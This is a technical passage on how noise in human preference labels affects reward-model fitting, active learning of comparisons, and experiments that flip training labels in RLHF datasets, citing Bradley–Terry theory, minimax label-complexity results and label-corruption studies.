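A rater who follows Luce's threshold rule, but has to pick a response, guesses whenever |Δ| is below the threshold δ. The choice probability p is one half throughout this band, so its slope is zero and the Fisher information about Δ is zero too. This includes Δ = 0, where Fisher information is highest under the Bradley–Terry model. A single label shows which response is better if |Δ| is outside the band, but no number of forced choices can show it if |Δ| is inside.

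With δ = 0.5, a pair with Δ = 0.4 is therefore useless for finding the better response, while a pair with Δ = 0.6 is ideal. Under Bradley–Terry, the two pairs would be almost equally informative.

Repeated labels inside the band can still help indirectly. Of the three summaries worth 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the rater can tell only the first and third apart, so the second must lie between them. If it were worth less than the first, it would be more than 0.5 below the third, and the rater would notice. The order within each close pair therefore follows from the order of the clear pair, provided the other two pairs are known to be close. Showing that a pair is close takes many labels if the rater is forced to guess, but only one if the rater can report a tie.

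Simulations such as B-Pref let the artificial rater declare a tie. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the estimated difference towards zero. Forcing the rater to guess has the same effect on average, but each guess pushes the estimate in a random direction, which adds noise.

### Close differences and hidden differences

Votes can also split evenly when one response is much better. For example, two answers to a medical question may both be fluent, but one gives a wrong dose that a reader would discover only by looking it up. Most raters won't look it up, so the votes will resemble those for a near-tie, even though a careful rater would see a large difference in reward.

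*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by replacing Δ in the Bradley–Terry formula with η + βΔ. The multiplier β is how much of the difference raters notice on that pair, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer. If both are known, the information about Δ is β²p(1 − p). Suppose η is zero and about 60 per cent of raters choose the first response. That could mean Δ = 0.4 with β = 1, or Δ = 2 with β = 0.2. A label carries 25 times as much information about Δ in the first case, but the votes look the same in both. More votes would only improve the estimate of the product βΔ.

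The multiplier can also differ between raters. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. The participants' estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Since information grows with β², a label on a near-tie from the most discerning participant carried about as much information as 36 from the least discerning one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose the rater and the pair together.

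A single label in this experiment carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, with averages falling from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Recording how long raters take might help distinguish close pairs from hidden differences. I'd be careful about applying this to text, though, because reading time depends heavily on length, and a rater who misses the wrong dose may well answer quickly.

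### Fitting the wrong noise model

The formulas so far give the information available to someone who knows how the labels arise, but most developers fit a plain Bradley–Terry model however the labels arise. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the better response in a pair with Δ = 3 gets 86 per cent of the votes, which corresponds to a difference of 1.83 under that model. At this flip rate, the difference implied by a single pair's votes can't exceed 2.2, however large the true gap.

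This shrinkage preserves the order of each pair, but it makes the labels inconsistent with any single set of scores. If three responses are spaced 3 apart, the votes imply a difference of 1.83 between neighbours, which would put the outer two 3.67 apart, but the votes on the outer pair imply only 2.18. The fitted scores can't match all three differences, and how closely they match each one depends on how many labels each pair receives.

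The example of the three summaries and the threshold rater shows how much the estimated rewards can depend on the number of labels each pair gets. If all three pairs get the same large number of labels, the Bradley–Terry model puts the best summary 1.5 above the worst. Doubling the number of labels comparing the best summary with the worst raises that estimate to 2.0, although the summaries and the rater's tastes haven't changed.

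Even the ranking can be wrong. In an example from Xing, response A is better than B, and B is better than C. About 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. The last figure is higher because the flaw in C is easier to see next to B. Most raters prefer A in both of its comparisons, but with equal numbers of labels on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model scores B highest. The large majority for B over C raises B's score too much, and more labels in the same proportions wouldn't correct the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar example with four responses in two groups. Comparisons between the groups favour one group overall, but the fitted model gives the other a higher average reward.

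These examples are constructed, and milder departures from the model do less damage. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) reports simulations in which the noise differed in shape or scale from what the fitted model assumed. One item's estimated score was off by more than 0.16 on average, but the estimated effects of the items' measured characteristics remained unbiased.

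Xing also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing language models, to test whether any single set of scores fits real votes. Dropping ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Inconsistencies of the A, B, C kind accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, against an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.008), but it is small, since the best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits per vote. Averaging over many prompts and voters could have produced some of the inconsistency or hidden more of it. The test compared whole language models, so it doesn't show how well Bradley–Terry describes individual responses, which are what reward models score.

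The choice of pairs affects how precise the estimates are and, if the assumed model is wrong, also what they converge to. In the A, B, C example, A would come first if raters judged B against C less than about half as often as the other pairs. Uncertainty sampling favours the two 60–40 pairs, so it would move the result towards the correct ranking. With the threshold rater, it makes the result worse because it concentrates on the two pairs where the votes split evenly, and a model fitted only to those would score all three summaries the same.

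*Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach, 2006) analysed this problem for the family of models that includes linear Bradley–Terry. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) illustrates it with two models trained on selectively sampled data. The model with the right form still predicted unseen cases well, while the one with the wrong form got worse. A standard remedy is to weight the selected items so that they represent the whole pool. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that such weights improve linear regression. But with large neural networks and little data, selection bias can help, so correcting for it may do harm. A developer who fits only the last layer on fixed features is closer to the linear case than one who trains the whole network.

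## Theory of active learning when noise peaks at the boundary

If raters never erred, an algorithm that chose which pairs they compared could find some decision boundaries with exponentially fewer labels than random selection needs. Rater errors remove much of that advantage, because the algorithm ends up asking about the pairs that raters judge least reliably. The remaining advantage depends on how common near-ties are and how much it matters to order them correctly.

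### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a developer has many pairs of email drafts. In every pair, one draft is warmer by the same amount and longer by anywhere from 0 to 100 words. The rater prefers the warmer draft until the number of extra words passes some threshold, which the developer wants to find. If the rater never errs, the developer can ask about a pair in the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Seven questions narrow the range from 100 words to less than one, because 2⁷ = 128. Randomly chosen pairs would require about 100 labels for the same precision.

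Now suppose the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, and Δ falls linearly from 2 at no extra words to −2 at 100, so the threshold is at 50 words. The rater picks the better draft about 60 per cent of the time at 10 words from the threshold, but only 51 per cent at one word. For a majority vote to be right 95 per cent of the time, it needs about 70 labels at 10 words and about 6,800 at one word. Halving the distance quadruples the number of labels, so the last question needs about three times as many as all the earlier ones together. Asking each question only once is unreliable, because a single wrong answer can discard the half of the range that contains the threshold.

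The developer may not need to be so precise. Theorists usually measure success by excess error, how much more often a model disagrees with raters' labels than the best possible model does. They write it as ε, the symbol used earlier for the flip probability. If raters split 60–40 on a pair, a model that orders the pair wrongly disagrees with 60 per cent of the labels instead of 40, so the excess on that pair is 0.2. In general, the excess on a misordered pair is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first response. A threshold that is off by 10 words misorders a tenth of the email pairs, but the excess on those pairs averages about 0.1, so ε is about 0.01.

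The developer therefore only has to find the threshold to within 10 words to reach an excess error of 1 per cent. This takes on the order of 100 well-chosen labels. Random selection needs on the order of 1,000, because only a small fraction of random pairs fall close enough to the threshold to help.

### Conditions on the noise

The email example makes a specific assumption about how noise and near-ties are distributed. General results use weaker assumptions, of which three are common.

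Under bounded noise, also known as Massart noise, the chance of a wrong label is at most some β < ½ on every pair. Flip noise by itself satisfies this, with β equal to the flip probability. Choice noise satisfies it only if reward differences are bounded away from zero. For β = 0.4, for example, the two rewards in every pair must differ by at least 0.41.

The Tsybakov condition allows labels to be arbitrarily close to coin tosses but limits how many pairs are like that. For every γ > 0, the share of pairs with |p − ½| ≤ γ can be at most

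C · γ^(α/(1−α)),

where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = ½ the exponent is 1, so halving γ halves the permitted share of near-ties. This describes the email drafts, and any other pool in which reward differences spread evenly through zero. At α = ⅔ the exponent is 2, and halving γ cuts the share to a quarter. As α approaches 1, near-ties disappear and the condition approaches bounded noise. As α approaches 0, it stops restricting anything.

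The UltraFeedback figures give a rough idea of what α might be in real data. About a quarter as many pairs have a score gap below 0.5 as below 1.0, which would suggest α ≈ ⅔. But language models assigned those scores, nobody knows how the gaps relate to human choice probabilities, and two points are too few to show the shape of the curve near zero.

Under agnostic noise, errors can fall anywhere. The only assumption is that the best model in the model class disagrees with at most a share ν of the labels. Raters may be systematically wrong on some pairs, and the class may contain no model that orders every pair correctly.

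A rater who follows Luce's threshold rule but has to guess on close pairs violates both bounded noise and the Tsybakov condition, since the share of pairs they guess on doesn't shrink to zero as γ does. However, misordering those pairs doesn't add to excess error, because no model can predict the guesses.

### How many labels each condition requires

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, work out how many labels the best possible algorithm needs in the worst case under each condition. They attribute the Tsybakov condition to Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) and list Castro and Nowak (2006, 2008) among the earlier analyses of active learning with noisy labels. The table applies Hanneke and Yang's results to a single threshold. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, so the numbers show only orders of magnitude. "Passive" means the labels come from randomly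 drawn pairs.

| Noise | Active | Passive | Active, ε = 0.01 | Passive, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | log(1/ε) | 1/ε | 7 | 100 |
| Bounded, β = 0.1 | log(1/ε)/(1 − 2β)² | 1/((1 − 2β)ε) | 10 | 125 |
| Tsybakov, α = ⅔ | (1/ε)^(2−2α) | (1/ε)^(2−α) | 22 | 460 |
| Tsybakov, α = ½ | (1/ε)^(2−2α) | (1/ε)^(2−α) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tsybakov, α = ⅓ | (1/ε)^(2−2α) | (1/ε)^(2−α) | 460 | 2,200 |
| Agnostic, ν = ⅓ | ν²/ε² | (ν + ε)/ε² | 1,100 | 3,400 |

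Bounded noise adds little to the number of labels the search needs, because a fixed number of votes settles each question. With near-ties, the number of labels grows as a power of 1/ε instead of its logarithm. Choosing which pairs to label still reduces that number by a factor of (1/ε)^α, which is 10 when α = ½ and ε = 0.01. In the agnostic case, the reduction is only a factor of about 1/ν, however small ε is. A realistic value for ν is ⅓, which is about the share of wrong labels in the Bradley–Terry simulation described earlier.

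Reward models have many features, and with more than one feature, active learning can lose most of its advantage over passive learning even without noise. Hanneke and Yang measure the difficulty of a class of models by its star number. Suppose that, for each item in a set, a given model in the class can be paired with another that disagrees with it on that item and no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. An algorithm has to check these items one by one, because the answer on one reveals nothing about the next. A single threshold has a star number of 2. For linear rules on two or more features, the star number is infinite, and noiseless active learning then needs on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, about as many as passive learning.

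Near-ties remove this difference when α is at most ½. Hanneke and Yang prove that the active rate of (1/ε)^(2−2α) then holds for every class with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity that for linear rules is about the number of features. The number of labels needed is also proportional to that dimension. When the star number is infinite, choosing pairs actively instead of at random reduces the number of labels by a factor of (1/ε)^α for α up to ½ and (1/ε)^(1−α) above it. The reduction is greatest at α = ½, which is the case where reward differences spread evenly through zero.

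Unlike uncertainty sampling, the algorithm behind this result groups similar items and collects labels within a group until the majority is clear. If that takes too many labels, it discards the item, and it does so more readily as the data grow. The final model has to fit only the remaining items. Hanneke and Yang explain that without discarding items, the algorithm could use most of its label budget on items whose labels are nearly random, although errors on those items add little to ε.

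These rates hold without any assumption about how p changes away from the boundary. A developer who trusts the Bradley–Terry model can learn from every label, because even answers at 0 or 100 extra words help locate the threshold. If the slope of Δ is known in the email example, the Fisher information formula gives a standard error of 10 words after about 33 random labels, compared with 25 if every pair lay at the threshold, so the tenfold advantage of choosing pairs almost disappears. Labels near the boundary are mainly worth collecting when the developer doubts the model, because they locate the threshold without relying on the shape of the curve elsewhere.

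A different kind of misspecification, in which no model in the class orders every pair correctly, hurts active learning more. The Tsybakov results assume that such a model exists. Hanneke and Yang also study a weaker condition, which requires only that any model that differs widely from the best one in the class is also much worse. Under this condition, active learning saves at most a logarithmic factor in labels for some classes with an infinite star number. This limit may apply to a reward model whose features miss something that raters care about.

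### The cost of misordering a near-tie

Excess error weights a misordered pair by |2p − 1|, which under the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.05 when Δ = 0.1 and about 0.76 when Δ = 2. This weighting is sensible because |2p − 1| is roughly |Δ|/2 for small differences, so the weight is roughly proportional to the reward a user loses by getting the worse response.

Excess error understates the seriousness of a mistake when raters overlook a large difference between two answers. If 51 per cent of them prefer a medical answer with the correct dose to a fluent one with the wrong dose, misordering the two adds only 0.02 to the excess error on that pair. An algorithm that minimises excess error would stop collecting labels for the pair early, just as it would for two near-identical emails.

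A developer who counts every misordered pair equally, however close it is to indifference, needs many more labels. In the email example, misordering no more than 1 per cent of pairs means finding the threshold to within one word. Without an assumed curve, that takes on the order of 10,000 chosen labels or a million random ones, compared with 100 and 1,000 for an excess error of 1 per cent. No finite number of labels is enough to order every pair correctly unless the closest pair is at least some minimum distance from indifference.

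### Ranking from comparisons

Ranking 100 responses means ordering 4,950 pairs, but most of those orders can be inferred from others. An efficient sorting method needs about n log₂ n comparisons for n items, or about 660 here. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that known features can reduce the number further. They assume that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space and that a person ranks items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Ranking by a weighted sum of features is a special case.

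Their algorithm takes the items in random order and requests a comparison only if earlier answers don't already determine the result. Once it has ranked k items, the chance that a comparison with a new item is still undetermined falls in proportion to 1/k², so the average total number of comparisons requested grows only as d log n. Choosing comparisons at random or in advance instead would require nearly all 4,950.

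With noisy answers, the algorithm can put each open question to several people and take the majority. Jamieson and Nowak show that about

d · (1 − 2p)^(−2) · log² n

comparisons are enough on average, where p here means the highest error rate on any pair. The factor (1 − 2p)^(−2) is 1.6 for an error rate of 10 per cent, 25 for 40 per cent, and 400 for 47.5 per cent, the Bradley–Terry error rate at Δ = 0.1. Since the analysis uses one value of p for all pairs, a single near-tie raises the number of votes on every question. Stopping each vote as soon as the result is clear would confine that cost to the close pairs.

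Majority votes help only if the errors are independent. When one person gives all the answers, asking again may produce the same wrong answer, which Jamieson and Nowak call a persistent error. If two possible rankings differ in just one comparison, only the answer to that comparison can distinguish them, so no method can identify the exact ranking with a probability above 1 − p, however large the budget.

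Jamieson and Nowak avoid some persistent errors by asking about other items. To order responses A and B, the algorithm looks for responses that might lie between them and compares each with both A and B. If the two answers agree on the order of A and B, they count as one vote, so "A beats C" and "C beats B" together are a vote for A. This works for responses that are far apart, because many others lie between them. Close responses have too few between them, so the algorithm leaves one of the two out of the ranking and continues. It can place that response later if further answers settle its position, or guess without a guarantee.

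They tested the method on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, using judgments that could not be repeated. With the sounds placed in two dimensions, the method used 14.5 per cent of the comparisons, and its rankings contradicted 31 per cent of all the human labels. Rankings read directly from the positions, which the researchers had fitted to all the judgments, contradicted 23 per cent. Voting through other items also requires errors on different pairs to be independent. A rater who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will always favour a response that names him over one that doesn't, so the votes will agree on the wrong order.

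The number of near-ties an algorithm has to resolve depends on what the ranking is for. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, score each item by its probability of beating a randomly chosen rival. They use no features, and prove that the number of comparisons grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the items. When the goal is to find the top 10 of 100 items, an item's gap is its distance from the cutoff between tenth and eleventh place, so the algorithm can drop most items early. With evenly spaced scores, the active method needs on the order of n² comparisons, or 10,000, whereas random selection needs n³, or a million. For a complete ranking, an item's gap is the distance to its nearest neighbour. Every item then has a close rival, so by the same formula the active method also needs on the order of n³ comparisons.

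Heckel and colleagues also show that assuming the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor when choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The model helped much more in the email example because all the labels there informed a single unknown threshold, whereas here each item has its own unknown score. In simulations with ten items, they replaced a fraction of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random numbers. Two algorithms designed for more structured models then often picked the wrong winner, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm, which assumes no such model, remained reliable.

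### Ordering every pair in a pool

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to order every pair in a finite pool correctly with high probability. They assume a linear reward model, so Δ = θ·z for a pair with feature difference z. As labels come in, the developer can compute a confidence interval for each pair's Δ. Once the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the order is settled, even if the size of Δ is still very uncertain.

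Standard designs ignore where the interval lies. A D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about θ, and a G-optimal design reduces the largest standard error of any pair. Zhao and Jun instead divide the standard error by the reward difference. If λ gives the share of labels that goes to each pair, and H(λ) is the resulting Fisher information per label, they choose λ to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

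√(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / |Δ|.

A pair with Δ = 2 and a standard error of 0.5 has a ratio of standard error to Δ of 0.25, while a pair with Δ = 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.5. A G-optimal design would concentrate on the first pair, while Zhao and Jun's design concentrates on the second. The labels can also come from other pairs that reveal the relevant weights.

Two pairs with the same Δ can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones are those with large differences that nearly cancel out. Suppose warmth and brevity each have a weight of 1, and the developer has estimated the two weights independently, each with a standard error of 0.05. If two drafts differ only by 0.1 points of warmth, Δ is 0.1 and its standard error is 0.005, so the order is clear. If one draft is 2 points warmer and the other is 1.9 points briefer, Δ is again 0.1, but its standard error is about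 0.14, so the order is uncertain.

The ideal design depends on the true θ, which is unknown, so the algorithm has to approximate that design. After a warm-up batch of labels, each round designs a batch for the pairs that are still undecided, refits the model, and removes every pair whose estimated difference exceeds a cutoff that halves each round. When no pairs remain, the algorithm collects fresh labels for all the comparisons from those rounds and fits the final model to them alone. This doubles the number of labels the rounds require, but the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers did not influence which pairs received labels.

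Zhao and Jun prove that the final model orders every pair correctly with high probability. The number of labels is at most a logarithmic factor times ρ*, the square of the smallest achievable ratio, plus further terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates reliable. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features, reward differences of up to 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the warm-up formula alone requires more than 6 million labels. Zhao and Jun's practical version used 75 on a pool of this size. The theorem therefore shows how the number of labels grows as the pairs get harder to order, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels a real project needs.

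They also prove a lower bound. For any set of labels, the proof considers a rival θ that reverses the order of some pair but predicts almost the same answers. No algorithm can reliably order that pair until it has enough labels to distinguish the rival from the true θ. If no reward difference exceeds B, the algorithm needs at least about 8σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) · ρ* labels, again times a factor for the confidence level. The multiplier is 1.6 for B = 1, 0.36 for B = 3 and 0.02 for B = 6. The bound shows that the ρ* term is close to the best possible for moderate reward differences, but it leaves a wide gap when some pairs are very lopsided. It doesn't show that the warm-up and the other extra terms are necessary.

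A separate, simpler rule illustrates the possible savings. At each step it labels the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on the less likely side. This distance is the interval's half-width minus |Δ̂|, where Δ̂ is the current estimate of the reward difference. Zhao and Jun apply the rule to d pairs that each test a different feature. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference Δ_min (ε in their notation). A rule that uses only standard errors spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, for a total of order d/Δ_min². The simpler rule stops labelling each easy pair once its order is clear, and needs on the order of d + 1/Δ_min². With 100 pairs and Δ_min = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000. The proof uses intervals meant for a fixed design, although the rule chooses pairs based on earlier answers.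 Somewhat wider intervals would probably close this gap.

About half of those 200 labels go to the single near-tie. Ordering that pair correctly lowers the excess error, averaged over the pool, by only about 0.0005. With Δ_min = 0.01, roughly 99 per cent of the labels would go to that pair and the benefit would be a tenth as large. Such a budget makes sense only for a developer who needs every pair in the right order.

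The guarantees also require that no pair in the pool be exactly tied. A tied pair's interval will almost always contain zero, so the main algorithm never finishes and the simpler rule eventually uses all its remaining labels on that pair. A pair has the same effect if a threshold rater chooses each option equally often, or if two equally large groups have opposite tastes on it.

Both methods also assume that θ·z describes the choice probabilities exactly. If it doesn't, the intervals can shrink around the wrong value, as they could in the earlier example of responses A, B and C, and the algorithm will then treat a misordered pair as settled and remove it.

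### Leaving near-ties undecided

A developer can avoid these endless votes by letting the model abstain when a pair is too close to decide. Suppose the penalty is 1 for ranking a pair wrongly, 0 for ranking it correctly, and 0.4 for abstaining, slightly below the average penalty of 0.5 for guessing at random. The developer wants to do nearly as well as the best model that always answers. If raters split more evenly than 60–40, even that model errs more than 40 per cent of the time, so abstaining is at least as good. If they split more clearly than 55–45, a short vote can find the majority's choice, so the developer can nearly match that model by answering.

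Between 55–45 and 60–40, either choice is good enough. The search therefore doesn't need to find an exact edge, and each question needs only a fixed number of labels, however close it is to the threshold. If the loss for abstaining is ½ − γ, the total number of labels for the email example is on the order of log(1/ε)/γ², where ε is now the extra loss compared with the best model that always answers. This holds however many near-ties there are.

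With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 660 labels, more than the 100 that the search needed without abstaining. At ε = 0.000001, it gives about 2,000 instead of a million. Abstaining therefore reduces the number of labels only when the developer wants an excess error well below γ². The reduction disappears as the penalty for abstaining approaches the expected penalty for a random guess. It would also disappear if the model were compared with the best model that can itself abstain, because the developer would then have to find the exact point where raters split 60–40. Abstaining also can't make the search exponentially faster when it is already slow without noise, as in the worst case for linear rules with several features.

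Raters can also abstain, by reporting a tie. If a rater skips half of all questions regardless of the pair, the number of questions doubles. Skipped questions help locate the threshold when they depend on Δ. Suppose a rater has a just noticeable difference of 0.5, reports a tie on every closer pair, and answers correctly on the rest. In the email example, that rater reports ties from 37.5 to 62.5 extra words. Two noiseless searches of about seven questions each find the two ends of this range, and the threshold lies halfway between them if the rater is equally sensitive in both directions.

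Raters who often abstain and sometimes err can also help, provided the answers they do give are reliable. Suppose a rater responds to only 1 per cent of questions at one word from the threshold, but is right 90 per cent of the time when responding. The developer can then learn which draft is better from a few hundred questions, whereas the Bradley–Terry rater needed about 6,800 votes at the same distance. If the rare answers were right only 51 per cent of the time, the developer would need about 6,800 of them, and so about 680,000 questions. It would then be better to ignore the answers and map how often the rater responds, since the response rate falls as questions approach the threshold from either side.

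## Experiments that add noise to training labels

Because nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, researchers measure the effect of errors by taking labels they treat as correct, corrupting a known share of them, and checking how much worse the trained model becomes. Most swap the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a standard protocol. The paper presents these swaps as a model of noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations, but random swaps imitate mistaken clicks, not choice noise or stable disagreement.

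### Labels reversed at a fixed rate

Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random shrinks the estimated reward differences but preserves the order of each pair. When 30 per cent of the labels are flipped, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate of 0.76 for a true difference of 3. For near-ties, the number of labels needed to learn the right order grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip probability.

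In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, as a reward model. The table compares the loss of accuracy on 8,552 held-out pairs with the theoretical increase in labels.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Share of the advantage over guessing lost | Labels needed on near-ties |
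|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | not tested | not tested | 25 times |
| 45% | not tested | not tested | 100 times |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | no number is enough |

As more labels were flipped, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses fell much faster than accuracy. It halved at 16 per cent flips for DeBERTa and at 33 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. Flips would shrink this difference even if the model still ordered every pair correctly, so changes in order are better evidence of damage, though Wu treats the smaller difference as damage that does not show up in accuracy. With 10 per cent flips, the model ordered 11 per cent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but two models trained on the original labels would also disagree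 on some pairs. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30 per cent flips, so models trained on noisier labels seem to have relied more on length.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, ran a similar test on four datasets with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their peak accuracy. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A model with a peak accuracy of 70 per cent would keep 71 per cent of that peak by guessing. The lowest figure, 78.9 per cent, was for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. If its peak were 70 per cent, its accuracy would have fallen to 55 per cent, and it would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. On UltraFeedback and the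 Chatbot Arena data, every model kept at least 92 per cent of its peak accuracy.

Noise already in the labels may explain why HH-RLHF did worse. Im and Li cite estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of its labels are wrong, though these estimates probably include honest choices between nearly equal responses. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 30 per cent at random raises the share of wrong labels to 40 per cent. Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent is measured as a fall from 70 to 65.

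The predictions of Shen, Sharma and Qin's models moved towards 50 per cent as more training labels were flipped. Flipping 30 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels reduced the calibration error on one test from 0.183 to 0.086. This error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. The model trained on the original labels had been too confident, and the flips happened to offset this. But a low calibration error doesn't show that the estimated reward differences are accurate, because a model that predicted 50 per cent for every pair would have no calibration error.

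*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, to 0.757 with half, and to 0.532 with all of them. Randomising half of the labels is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter, and after this conversion the losses are similar to Wu's.

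Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe their noise as ambiguity, but it is also unrelated to the reward difference, Δ. They simulated 16,384 comparisons with Δ between −4 and 4, then gave a random 10 to 80 per cent of the pairs new choice probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of altered pairs rose, a small neural network trained on the labels chose worse responses and its results varied more between runs. Luo and colleagues conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs.

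In the experiment, a clear pair with Δ = 4 was as likely to get a nearly random label as a near-tie with Δ = 0.1. On average, this noise is equivalent to flipping 5 to 40 per cent of all labels. The experiment therefore shows that random labels on clear pairs are harmful, but it provides little evidence about filtering out real near-ties. Luo and colleagues also prove that a reward model chooses better responses when few prompts have a second-best response that is almost as good as the best. That result compares different populations of prompts and doesn't imply that removing near-ties from a given dataset helps.

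### Accuracy and win rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report much greater sensitivity to noise. Adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower the win rate, which is how often the trained model's response beats the original model's, by 30 points. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and reply helpfully in dialogues. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It supplied the labels that the team then corrupted, and it judged the responses.

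Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different noise levels. Below 30 per cent noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40 per cent. Shen, Sharma and Qin also found that performance held up until 30 to 40 per cent of labels were flipped, and Wu's model lost far more accuracy between 30 and 50 per cent flips than between 0 and 30. This may be because the number of labels needed rises faster at high noise levels. In the last column of the table, it rises by a factor of 1.8 when flips go from 10 to 20 per cent, and by a factor of 4 when they go from 40 to 45 per cent.

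The choice of measure probably explains some of the remaining difference. Wu's reward model could lose only about 17 points of accuracy, while a win rate can fall much further. Win rate also depends on the size of the reward differences. With the drift penalty τ set to 1, as in the earlier example, a difference of 3 multiplies the odds of producing the better response by 20. If flips shrink the difference to 0.76, the factor is only 2.1. This may be one reason a stronger penalty didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments and sometimes made results worse.

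Wu ran a better test of this explanation, measuring both accuracy and response quality for the same models. Each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Using the model trained on the original labels to pick responses raised the average score by 0.335, while using the model trained with 50 per cent of labels flipped gave no improvement. But the model trained on the original labels also scored the responses, so no other model could beat it. And with half the labels flipped, the labels carry no information, so a model trained on them should do no better than chance on any measure.

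### Noise concentrated near ties

A given number of wrong labels should do less harm if they fall on near-ties. At the start of training, each label pulls the weights towards the features of the response it favours, in proportion to the feature difference. In a linear reward model, a wrong label at Δ = 0.1 therefore pulls the weights the wrong way with only a thirtieth of the force of one at Δ = 3. Suppose reward differences are normally distributed and Bradley–Terry choices make a third of the labels wrong. The average pull towards the correct weights is then about as strong as it would be if 19 per cent of labels were flipped uniformly at random.

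The scaling simulation mentioned earlier, in which Bradley–Terry sampling changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels, fits this expectation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that the square-root-logarithmic trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the model could average out errors only across different pairs. The paper's theory predicts the same trend with noisy labels, but only with a larger number of comparisons. The simulation didn't test uniform flips, so it doesn't show how much it helped that the errors fell near ties.

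Sun and colleagues also used choice noise in their more than 12,000 training runs. A gold reward model labelled each pair correctly with probability σ(βΔ). With 40,000 labels, they varied β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the error rate from 38 to 5 per cent. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry reward models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, classifiers that judged each response separately lost less quality. A higher β both reduces errors and confines them to closer pairs, so these runs can't separate the two effects.

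Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise at the same overall error rate. One simulated rater flipped labels uniformly, another followed the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable amount of noise, and a third added random errors to the gold scores before comparing them. The second and third raters both concentrate their mistakes near ties. They found no significant difference in win rate between the three types and concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type does not.

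That conclusion may be too broad. The table shows how often the Bradley–Terry rater gave the wrong label under their noise settings for the summarisation task.

| Reward difference Δ | Wrong labels at 20% overall noise | Wrong labels at 40% overall noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 47% |
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 3% | 32% |

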